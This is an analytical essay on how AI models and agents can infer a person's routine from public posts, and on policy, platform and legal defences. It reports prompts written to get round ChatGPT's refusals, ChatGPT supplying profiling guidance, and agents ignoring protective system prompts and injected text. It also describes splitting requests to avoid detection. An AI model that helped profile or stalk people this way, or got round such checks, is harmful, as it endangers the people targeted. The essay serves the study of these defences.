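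Training makes a model likely to refuse new requests that resemble the ones it learned to refuse, rather than giving it a list of banned requests. "Find out where my ex lives" resembles many of them, but a request to count 400 posts by hour looks like ordinary office work. Developers also have to discourage needless refusals, because a model that declined every question about a person couldn't help with a biography or a job reference.

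### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban users from harassing people or attempting to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". They also ban classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits. They don't mention home addresses or routines, so it is unclear whether they cover a routine inferred from public posts. Nissenbaum would judge an inferred fact by the norms for sharing that kind of fact, and few people share when their home is empty.

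Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific. It bans tracking people's location, movements or online activities without their consent, including "through analysis of previously collected data". That would cover a study of teaspoon_atlas's old posts. Another clause bans unmasking or locating pseudonymous people and compiling dossiers on individuals, but only when done "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The policy allows journalism and consensual tracking unless they serve a banned purpose.

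According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes that took effect on 12 November clarify existing rules, and some respond to surveillance misuse the company had seen in the past year. An earlier Anthropic help page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, tells users not to have agents monitor people's online activities, behaviours or movements "without notification or consent". Read literally, this would allow a stalker to monitor someone after telling them about it, although the main policy's ban on intimidation would still apply.

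These rules don't determine what a chatbot will do. Chen and colleagues tested the assistants built into major platforms by sending each one ten queries asking for profiles of randomly chosen usernames. Google's, Microsoft's and X's assistants produced profiles when asked directly, while Reddit's and WeChat's refused.

The choice of language model doesn't seem to explain the difference. Reddit's and Google's assistants both used Google's Gemini models. WeChat and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu both used DeepSeek-R1, but Zhihu's assistant produced profiles. This evidence is weak, because each platform received only ten queries and some of the products also used other models, but it suggests that refusals depend partly on the instructions and data that a company gives its assistant.

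### The same request from different people

Someone might paste 400 posts into a chatbot and ask when their author is usually away from home. The person asking may be the posts' author checking what strangers could learn, a journalist checking a politician's account of where they were, or an ex-partner who wants to know when a flat is empty. Anthropic's policy would allow the first two uses and ban the third, but all three people could send the same prompt.

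The chatbot could ask why the user wants to know, but the ex-partner could falsely claim to have written the posts. A service could check that claim by making the user log in to the account. This would help authors, but not journalists, who don't control the accounts they investigate. It also wouldn't help someone collecting a harasser's posts as evidence for the police.

A chatbot that refused every request to compile a profile would also block people trying to find and remove information about themselves. When Chen and colleagues' agent profiled volunteers, 75% of them found information that others had published without their consent. The researchers used the agent's reports to help volunteers request deletions, and publishers removed the original pages and later copies.

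A stalker can split an analysis of someone's routine into separate requests. Summarising posts, counting them by hour and looking up a choir's rehearsal night are all ordinary tasks, so a model that receives only one of these requests has little reason to refuse it. The danger comes from combining the answers to learn about one person.

### A test of ChatGPT in 2026

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how readily ChatGPT helps with surveillance, using 110 prompts on seven subjects, from camera networks to propaganda. Half the prompts were plain requests, and half were written to get round refusals. Hussain ran each prompt in a new session on ChatGPT's public website, without logging in, between March and May 2026.

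ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%) and 40 of the 55 others (73%). The two groups of requests were for different things, so the difference in rates doesn't show how much the wording mattered.

Seventeen of the prompts concerned individuals, with topics such as profiling a person from a name and city, inferring a home address from geotagged posts, and linking anonymous accounts to people. Nine were plain requests and eight were written to get around refusals. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on the first attempt for 12 of the 17, the 70.6% reported in the study. In reply to one plain request, it described in general terms how to infer someone's likely addresses and approximate their daily routine.

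Hussain warns that the rates describe only this set of prompts, so the 70.6% does not estimate how often ChatGPT would help a stalker. Hussain chose and adjusted the prompts after trying early versions on ChatGPT, and one person judged all the replies. A stricter automated classifier counted 10 of the 17 replies as harmful, including four of the nine replies to plain requests.

The study also didn't test whether the guidance would work on a real person. Hussain accepts that much of it is probably scattered across other sources, and did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search. Most of the published examples are requests for methods, whereas Dupré had asked chatbots for named people's addresses, and ChatGPT declined. ChatGPT could refuse to look up an address and still explain how investigators find one.

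Users sometimes find ways around refusals, and ChatGPT occasionally declined a request but supplied usable material anyway. A count of refusals can therefore overstate how much protection they give.

ChatGPT gave guidance for 11 of the 12 prompts that openly combined several kinds of surveillance, the highest share for any subject. Hussain concludes that the model failed to recognise the added risk of combining harmless-looking parts. The sample is small, and these prompts were about systems such as social scoring rather than one person's routine. But if a model overlooks a combination stated openly, it is unlikely to detect one spread over several conversations.

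### An instruction to protect routines

Chen and colleagues tested whether a company could prevent profiling by adding a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's request. They instructed the model not to help identify or profile private individuals, and listed routines, precise home and work locations, health, beliefs and close relationships as protected. They also instructed it to refuse briefly, give a reason and suggest a safer alternative.

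The researchers tried this instruction with four language models at four stages of their profiling agent's work:

- deciding which search results were worth reading
- extracting facts from a page
- updating the list of facts
- drawing conclusions from several sources

The models refused nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations. The exception was GPT-4o at the last stage, where the defence succeeded 6.88% of the time, or about 35 times in 510. Even this figure may overstate refusals, because badly formatted output also counted as a success. The agent retries failed operations up to five times, so an occasional refusal might only delay it.

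Chen and colleagues explain that the agent's requests look like ordinary steps in a procedure. A request to judge whether a web page is relevant doesn't look like an attempt to learn when someone leaves home. The last stage is the most important for inferring routines, because that is where the agent combined posts from two cities into a weekly journey.

The result is strong evidence that this instruction can't be relied on to stop this agent. It doesn't show how well the instruction would work in an ordinary chat, where a user might ask directly for someone's routine. The four models were also at least a year old by late 2026, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

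The instruction makes no exception for people who want to check their own exposure, so a model that followed it strictly might have refused the volunteers' requests. Chen and colleagues also propose a filter that would detect repeated profiling steps instead of judging each request separately, but they didn't test it.

### Limits on an agent's tools

A company can also restrict what an agent can do, whatever reason the user gives. Nobody appears to have published a test of the following four limits against profiling, so their likely effects are inferred.

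**People searches.** A service could stop its agent from looking up private people's addresses, phone numbers and relatives, or remove data brokers' pages from its search results. This would prevent lookups like the one Grok performed for Dupré. It would also hinder people tracing a lost relative, serving court papers or finding out which brokers list their own address. A stalker could still buy an address from a people-search website for about a dollar, and many ex-partners already know it.

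Blocking an agent from opening people's social media profiles would do more to protect their routines, because it finds posts and their times there. The agent worked out the volunteer's weekly journey from a public account that it reached through a link on their homepage. This limit would have stopped the agent at the homepage.

Much of what the agent found about other people came from university and academic websites, which this limit would leave open. But about half of the study's main participants were scholars, and other targets may have more of their information on social media. A stalker could also get around the limit by copying teaspoon_atlas's 400 posts into a chat by hand in an afternoon, though this would be impractical for someone profiling 10,000 accounts. The limit would also stop users from having an agent summarise a politician's statements, check an online seller's history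 or review their own account.

An agent that cannot run code on collected posts would have more trouble estimating when the person who wrote them sleeps. But timestamps could just as easily record a shop's sales, so a general ban on counting events by hour would affect a lot of ordinary work. It also would not stop a stalker from doing the same count in a spreadsheet.

A narrower limit would let the agent run code, but stop it from both collecting one person's posts and analysing when they were posted in the same task. This would mainly stop people who can't do the analysis themselves, who gain most from an agent. Sleep researchers and people studying their own habits would need an exemption.

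**Memory.** Many assistants can carry information from one conversation to the next. An assistant that couldn't store facts about other people could not detect on its own that teaspoon_atlas's quiet evening had moved from Tuesday to Thursday. A stalker could get around this limit, with some extra effort, by keeping notes and pasting them into each conversation. The limit would also inconvenience someone who wants an assistant to remember an elderly parent's appointments.

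Removing memory could make refusals less likely. An assistant that still has last week's angry messages about an ex-partner has a reason to refuse when the same user asks it to count someone's posts by hour. Without those messages, it has only the request to go on. Hussain ran every prompt without memory, so the study can't show whether earlier conversations would have made ChatGPT more cautious.

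### Monitoring whole accounts

A company can look for patterns across an account even when its model processes only one request at a time. Twenty requests about the same person's posts, gym and new partner over two months are much more worrying than any single request. Anthropic's policy allows the company to warn, slow down, suspend or close an account that it suspects of breaking the rules. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but doesn't separate stalking or surveillance from other violations.

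Some published cases do involve profiling. According to Hussain, OpenAI banned accounts in February 2025 that had used ChatGPT to debug a program for finding human rights protests on social media. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account the company banned in June 2026. Its user was building a commercial surveillance system and gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, asking for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings. The requests could pass for market research only if viewed one batch at a time. Anthropic found the operation while it was still a pilot.

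Monitoring has also missed some misuse. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" against a group of accounts linked to Chinese police and state security. In one case, Claude complied over many sessions before the company intervened.

These cases show that monitoring can catch organised profiling, but they don't show what share it catches. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, and nearly all the surveillance operations it describes were state-aligned. One used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, while an ex-partner might need only a dozen requests. OpenAI reported Zhou to the FBI after he described a plan to kill his former girlfriend, but a stalker who asks only for summaries and counts gives a company much less to notice.

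Stalkers are probably a small minority of the people who ask about someone else's posts, so even an accurate detector would mostly flag people who aren't stalkers. If 100,000 users ask such questions in a month and 100 of them are stalkers, a detector that flags 80% of the stalkers and 1% of everyone else would flag 80 stalkers and 999 other people. About 7% of the people flagged would be stalkers.

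A company that closed all 1,079 accounts would therefore lock out about 12 other people for every stalker. Some of them might be journalists, or stalking victims who regularly check their stalker's posts to stay safe. Having staff review the flagged accounts would reduce these mistakes, but strangers would then read private conversations, including those of victims. OpenAI lets users appeal, which helps someone whose account it has wrongly closed but doesn't undo the loss of privacy.

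Monitoring also works poorly when a company can't link a user's requests to each other. Hussain used ChatGPT without an account, and anyone can split their requests among several companies, as the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh did.

### Models that run privately

Most of these defences are absent when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its replies, so anyone can download and run it. There is no account to suspend, and no company sees the requests. The person running the model also chooses its system prompt, tools and stored memory. The downloaded model initially retains its refusal training, but that person can alter the model to weaken or remove it.

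Qwen3-Coder, one of the four models that Chen and colleagues tested, is open-weight. It never refused a request at any of the four stages, even with the protective instruction. The researchers used it through an online service, but someone running it privately could leave the instruction out.

However, running it privately is not easy, because its 480 billion parameters are far too many for an ordinary home computer. Smaller models need less equipment but are often less accurate, as Staab and colleagues found with Llama 2. A stalker could instead rent a computer or use a company that hosts open-weight models, but the hosting company might monitor the account.

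Privately run models have legitimate uses too. A journalist can analyse confidential material without sending it to an AI company, and the owner of teaspoon_atlas can check what the account reveals without giving a company a ready-made collection of its posts. When people run models themselves, no company can use refusals or account monitoring to distinguish these users from a stalker.

Unless the user already has copies of the posts, a private model still has to request them from the websites that publish them, and those websites can limit how much it collects.

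## Rate limits, hidden histories and coarser timestamps

Before anyone can analyse a person's posts, they have to collect them, and a website can slow this down with a rate limit. The time needed is:

time = *N* × (*P* / *B*) / *R*

Here *N* is the number of people, *P* is the number of posts by each person, *B* is the number of posts the website returns per request, and *R* is the number of requests it allows per minute. If each person has 1,000 posts and the website returns 100 per request, collecting one person's posts takes ten requests, and collecting the posts of 100,000 people takes a million.

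| Limit | One person | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests a minute | 6 seconds | 7 days |
| 5,000 requests an hour | 7 seconds | 8 days |
| 60 requests an hour | 10 minutes | 1.9 years |
| 10 requests a day | 1 day | 274 years |

A limit of ten requests a day would make most websites unusable for ordinary visitors but delay a stalker by only a day. It would also stop the stalker from checking for new posts every hour, which the other three limits would allow. A mass profiler can divide the work among many accounts. With 50 accounts, the 1.9 years in the third row would fall to two weeks.

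astral100, in *The Cost of Comprehension*, describes an agent that read about 2,000 posts from one account on Bluesky, a social network with an open API, and wrote a political profile within minutes. At 100 posts per request, that takes 20 requests, which few limits would prevent.

Lermen and colleagues still consider restricting access to data the most effective short-term measure for platforms. They recommend rate limits, detection of automated collection and restrictions on bulk exports, all of which make large-scale attacks harder. Chen and colleagues propose "context-aware rate-limiting" but did not test it. A platform could, for example, limit how much of one stranger's history a visitor can read in a day, even if the visitor reads little else. That would hinder a stalker more than an ordinary rate limit would, but it would also affect moderators, new fans and anyone checking a seller's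 reputation.

### Prices and limits at Reddit, X and GitHub

In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free reading access for programs. It charged $100 for access to 10,000 posts a month or $5,000 for a million, and doubled the cheaper plan's price in October 2024. From July 2023, Reddit limited programs with free access to 100 requests a minute and charged heavier users 24 cents per 1,000 requests. In November 2025 it also began requiring approval for new programs.

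At the 2023 prices, a mass profiler would have paid far more for posts from X than for posts from Reddit. Collecting 100 million posts from Reddit would have taken a million requests and cost $240, or about a quarter of a cent for each of the 100,000 people. The same number of posts from X would have cost $500,000, or $5 per person. AutoProfiler's language model cost 59 cents per account, so the posts from X would have cost more than analyzing them. Neither price affects someone who reads a single account in a web browser.

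Du and colleagues collected their data through the platforms' official APIs and followed the terms of service. Their 250 Reddit users averaged 857 posts and comments, so collecting them all would take about 2,250 requests, or less than half an hour at Reddit's free rate. Someone can therefore profile hundreds of very active people without breaking a platform's rules.

GitHub's API has allowed 60 requests an hour without an account and 5,000 with one. These limits do little to hide when code was committed, because copying a project with Git normally downloads its whole history at once. Programmers need that history to work on the code.

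The changes of 2023 also hurt researchers. Pushshift, an archive that many studies of Reddit had relied on, lost its access that May and later reopened only to moderators. In the EU, qualifying researchers can apply for data from the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), but they have to justify their project.

### Login walls and blocked agents

On 30 June 2023 Twitter began requiring visitors to log in to read posts. The next day Elon Musk announced temporary limits on reading, 600 posts a day for ordinary accounts and 6,000 for verified ones, and blamed automated collection of posts. The company soon raised the limits and let people open individual posts without logging in again. Even the limit of 600 would have let a stalker read all 400 of teaspoon_atlas's posts in one day.

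A login wall stops agents that have no account, but most stalkers can log in. It also lets a platform record what each account views and suspend accounts. Blocking a particular person has become less useful on X, where blocked users have been able to see the blocker's public posts since November 2024.

Websites can also try to turn away automated visitors. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that their usual response to AI agents is to deny access. A few companies that deliver web pages for many sites do most of the blocking. They generally rely on the name a program gives, without verifying it. Between a fifth and a quarter of the sites that accepted a test program under a browser's name blocked the same program when it identified itself as AI.

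This kind of blocking mostly affects programs that identify themselves honestly. The study recommends signed requests, which would let any operator prove its identity. These would help a website admit agents it trusts, but an unsigned program could still resemble an ordinary visitor, particularly if it read only one person's posts.

### Hidden histories, activity status and country labels

In June 2025 Reddit began letting users hide some or all of their posts and comments from their profile pages. Du and colleagues still say in their 2026 paper that Reddit doesn't allow this, which was true when they released the first version, a month before the change.

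The setting hides the list of a user's posts, but the posts remain in the communities where the user wrote them. A stranger would have to look through communities one at a time, use a search engine or find an older copy. An ex-partner who knows that teaspoon_atlas posts in a Chicago choir community could read the posts there. Hiding the history therefore makes posts somewhat harder to find, and it works best against people who know little about the account.

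It also keeps other users from easily checking whether a stranger offering medical advice claimed a different profession last week. When someone posts in a community, Reddit still lets that community's moderators see the person's full history for 28 days.

Activity status can reveal a routine even when someone posts nothing. Many messaging services show whether a contact is online or when they last were, and someone who checks often enough can work out when that person is awake. Since August 2022, WhatsApp has let users choose who can see when they are online. Where a service allows it, turning the status off is one of the easiest defences, and it hides exact times that posts don't contain.

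Country labels expose more information about users. In November 2025 X began to display the country or region where it believes an account is based, to help readers recognise foreign accounts that pose as local ones. The label also helps someone studying post times narrow down the user's time zone. The UK has only one time zone, but the US has several, so a US label would rule out London for teaspoon_atlas but could not separate Chicago from Cleveland. X lets users show a wider region instead, which hides more but gives readers less information about a suspicious account.

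Finer labels are riskier. In Chen and colleagues' example of the student with the acceptance email, a city label helped to reveal the university.

### Coarser timestamps

A platform could also publish less exact times. Nobody appears to have tested how well this would protect routines, but simple arithmetic gives a good idea.

Rounding post times to the hour would do very little to hide someone's routine. If posts are spread evenly within each hour, rounding gives each one an error with a standard deviation of 60/√12, or about 17 minutes. Over 400 posts, the error in their average time falls to 17/√400, which is less than a minute. The bedtime model is already off by more than an hour for 43% of people, so the added error would hardly matter to an observer.

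Moderators would notice coarser timestamps much more. Posts at exactly the same minute each day suggest an automated account, and several accounts that post within seconds of each other may have one operator. Rounding times to the hour hides both signs but leaves the nightly gap in a user's posts visible.

Even six-hour blocks can reveal the nightly gap in a user's posting. If the blocks started at 00:00, 06:00, 12:00 and 18:00 UTC, the one from 06:00 to 12:00 would be nearly empty for teaspoon_atlas, who almost never posts between 05:00 and 12:00.

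Showing only the date would remove the daily cycle from stored posts and leave a much weaker weekly pattern. At 4.4 posts a day, the account would have about 57 posts on 13 ordinary Tuesdays. Three hours of rehearsal each Tuesday would reduce that to about 47. Chance would often cause a difference that large, since the standard deviation of the count is about 7.5. A week's holiday would still show up as seven dates without posts.

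A date-only policy would not stop someone who watches the account live, because they can record when each post appears. Checking once an hour takes 24 requests a day and gives each post's time to the nearest hour. But they could not recover the hours of older posts, so at 4.4 posts a day they would need about eight weeks to collect the 250 posts that the bedtime model requires. Someone profiling many accounts would have to watch every one of them for those eight weeks.

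For coarser timestamps to work, a platform would have to remove the exact time everywhere, not only from the page. YouTube labels old comments with phrases such as "2 years ago", but its API supplies the exact time. X's post ID numbers also contain the time of posting. Until 2015, Twitter's API similarly exposed coordinates that the page didn't show.

Showing only dates would make some legitimate work harder. Sleep researchers could not study daily rhythms, journalists could not tell whether an official posted before or after an announcement, and a stalking victim's screenshots would be weaker evidence. A platform could keep the exact times and give them to moderators, approved researchers and courts. That seems a reasonable compromise for old posts, though users would have to trust the platform with the records and trust its choice of researchers.

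### Delayed posts

Users can blur their own timestamps by scheduling posts, but a fixed delay only shifts the pattern. If teaspoon_atlas always posted three hours late, the estimated bedtime would be 2 a.m. instead of 11 p.m. This would mislead a stranger, but an ex-partner who knew the real bedtime could correct for the delay.

A random delay hides more. If each delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *D* hours, the main 24-hour swing in posting shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

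sin(π*D*/24) / (π*D*/24)

Random delays of up to three hours leave 97% of the swing, delays of up to 12 hours leave 64%, and delays of up to 24 hours leave none. A delay therefore has to be very long to hide when someone sleeps, and few people want to wait until the next day to answer a friend's question. Sending replies immediately would reveal the pattern again.

Delaying posts hides a single absence much better than a weekly habit. Someone who posts their beach photographs after getting home doesn't reveal that the house is empty while they are away. However, a photograph of Tuesday's rehearsal still suggests where the poster will be next Tuesday, even if it goes up on Wednesday.

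### Separate accounts and deletion

Posting about the choir from a separate account would keep the evidence apart, as long as nobody linked the two accounts. Lermen and colleagues showed that models can link accounts by subject and opinion. Writing style is now a further risk.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Iyyer (2026) gave models a single text, with no web search and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly gave the username for 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. It also identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. Nobody had published those reviews, so the model could not have memorized them.

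The subject of a review may reveal its author's speciality, and the Reddit users were unusually active. Accuracy also depended on how much of a person's writing the model had seen in training, and the test did not cover people who deliberately changed their style. A second account is probably still useful for someone with a short posting history, but Iyyer concludes that defences are limited for someone who has written publicly for years.

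Deleting old posts leaves a newcomer with less to read, but it doesn't affect someone who already has copies. If teaspoon_atlas deleted each post after two weeks, only about 62 would be visible at any time, far fewer than the bedtime model needs. Deletion also destroys material the owner might want, such as a record of a harasser's replies.

Other services may keep information they already have. Chen and colleagues examined recent leaks in which AI search tools kept displaying profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts. The researchers reported the problems to the platforms. Two platforms asked for details, and only one indicated that it planned to act.

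### Rewriting posts and planting false clues

A language model can also remove revealing details from a draft before the user posts it. "Waiting for a hook turn" could become "waiting to turn", which keeps the complaint without pointing to Melbourne.

*Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) automates this by identifying and replacing the words that a language model relies on to infer a personal fact. It also adds text designed to make the model refuse. Together, these defences reduced the accuracy of open-weight models from about 50% to below 5%, but this result concerns facts inferred from text. Rewriting a post doesn't remove its timestamp or alter the skyline in its photograph. Using an online model to rewrite a post also means giving the original to another company.

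Text that tells a model to stop may not work on an agent. Chen and colleagues added such instructions and made-up facts to personal pages, then ran their profiling agent with four models. The defences worked at most 0.23% of the time, again counting badly formatted output as a success, and in most combinations they never worked. They used fixed wording from earlier work, and text optimised against a particular model might do better, but the page's owner can't know which model a stranger will use.

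False clues did little better in a small experiment by Paleka and colleagues. According to 爱范儿, one volunteer thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the birth year and home town on a social media profile, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn. The agent compared its sources and reported that the person was deliberately using mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was to make the agent use about 5% more of its budget.

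The experiment had only one volunteer, so it can't show how often false clues fail. Decoys are probably weakest when older, consistent records exist, because a false birth year contradicts several records of the true one. A false routine on a new account might be harder to disprove, but it could also send a stalker after someone else, which is a serious argument against inventing a gym or choir habit.

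### Reports on what a stranger could infer

People can't easily decide what to remove unless they know what their posts reveal. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson invited more than 250 people to try a new social network on which all the other users were artificial. Afterwards, those who agreed received a report on what a language model had inferred about them. The reports were often accurate, even for people who considered themselves protective of their data, and more accurate for those who had interacted more.

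Most participants said they expected to think more carefully about their online behaviour. The researchers asked immediately after the experiment, so the answers show only what participants intended to do. A report can also give false reassurance. In a preliminary test on single Reddit posts, GPT-4o, the model the researchers chose, put the writer in the right age group only 41% of the time. A stronger model, or one given more posts, might correctly infer what the report got wrong.

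*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) describes a tool that runs on the user's own computer and does not need a language model to analyse the posts. It uses a fixed set of questions and calculates a leakage rate:

leakage rate = (private facts that the public record supports) / (all private facts in the set)

If someone's public posts support 6 of 20 private facts, the rate is 30%. To find what to remove, the work draws on the minimal hitting set, a group of items that includes at least one from every explanation for an inference, with no unnecessary items. Suppose the skyline photograph and the train complaint together point to Chicago, and the thank-you to the choir does so by itself. Deleting the photograph and the thank-you removes both explanations, but deleting the photograph and the complaint would leave the thank-you, which still points to Chicago.

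Such a tool can find only the connections that its questions cover. But it lets people change two posts instead of abandoning an account, and it doesn't require them to send their history to an AI company. In Chen and colleagues' study, the reports also led several volunteers to stop posting on the riskiest platforms and to remove links between their accounts.

### What publishers can do

The volunteers in that study all said they had no control over the information about them. One reason is that much of it was on other people's websites. The researchers quote a student who had objected to appearing in a university's promotional articles with a full name, course and photograph. A teacher responded with a pep talk, and the articles went ahead.

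Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers remove hidden data from files, avoid linking people's profiles without permission, and use initials where a full name isn't necessary. They did not test these measures, but some of the files their agent collected did contain hidden data. Of 49 PDFs, 15 named the author and the software used. Seven of 49 images included details such as the creator, the camera model or, in some cases, the location.

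Readers seldom miss this data, so removing it is easier to recommend than removing names, since a prize helps a student less if employers can't find it. The choir could publish its concert dates, which audiences need, and send the rehearsal schedule only to members. It could also wait until the end of the season to post pictures, though pictures labelled "Tuesday rehearsal" would still reveal the weekly pattern.

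### Data protection and stalking law in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data even when it is public. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an inference about a person is itself personal data and that making the inference counts as processing. In its example, a borrower gives a lender her name and address, and an agent infers from them that she is a woman in a small town. She supplied her name and address, but not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a company needs a legal basis to infer teaspoon_atlas's bedtime, even from public posts.

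Many companies rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for processing personal data. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out three conditions. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the person's rights must not outweigh it. The guidelines cover only private organisations that collect data to train generative AI, but the same conditions apply to a firm that sells dossiers and relies on this basis. Such a firm would probably struggle to meet the third condition if it told strangers when a private person's home was empty.

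The GDPR is less useful against an individual stalker, because it exempts purely personal or household activity. An ex-partner who privately analyses posts might claim this exemption, but courts read it narrowly, and it generally does not cover publishing someone's details.

Criminal law is a better fit. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise repeated or continuous digital surveillance of a person's movements and activities, without consent or legal authority, when it is likely to cause serious harm. The definition makes no exception for public sources. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law. Prosecutors would still have to prove the surveillance and the likely harm.

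The DSA requires very large platforms to manage systemic risks, including risks to privacy. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) say that collecting less data and protecting data by default can help platforms meet this duty. The guidelines do not mention timestamps, but a regulator could reasonably ask a large platform why years-old posts need public timestamps to the second.

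### The law in the US

California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a consumer's profile as personal information, but it largely exempts publicly available information. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that the law can cover an inference even if a business drew it from public facts. The law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it gives no remedy against a former partner who uses a chatbot to infer someone's routine.

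Collecting public posts is hard to prosecute as hacking. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that automatically collecting data from pages open to everyone probably does not violate the main federal computer crime law. Requiring a login may therefore strengthen a platform's legal position as well as slow down strangers.

Federal stalking law does apply to individuals. It requires an intent to harm, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for such a purpose, and a course of conduct that causes reasonable fear or substantial emotional distress, or could reasonably be expected to. Someone who estimates a person's bedtime once and does nothing else would be hard to convict. If they then send messages about the target's evenings and wait outside the target's rehearsal, the estimate becomes evidence of intent. The law therefore usually applies only after the harassment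 has begun.

### The case for new legal limits

Paleka and colleagues want the law to provide some of the protection people once had because investigations were expensive. Without legal limits, they write, AI gives governments and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals". A government that can profile everyone cheaply could also find and punish its anonymous critics.

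They also want AI companies to test models for intrusive profiling before release, as they do for cyberattacks, 爱范儿 reports. Of the volunteers who answered the questionnaire, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. The volunteers had just read their own dossiers, which may have made them less tolerant of profiling than the general public.

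Legal limits would work best on organisations, which have budgets, staff and records that a court can examine. They would do less to stop a stalker who runs a private model and is already willing to break the law. Badly written limits could also stop journalists from investigating officials, or victims from documenting harassment. A government that wants to profile its critics is unlikely to restrict itself, so constitutions and independent courts would have to restrict it.

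A narrower law could restrict the sale of personal records. Paleka and colleagues' agent used records that were for sale, and Grok probably did too. The law would reduce what any agent or stalker could find, without anyone having to guess why a particular user was asking. It would not affect what people, their friends and their choirs publish.
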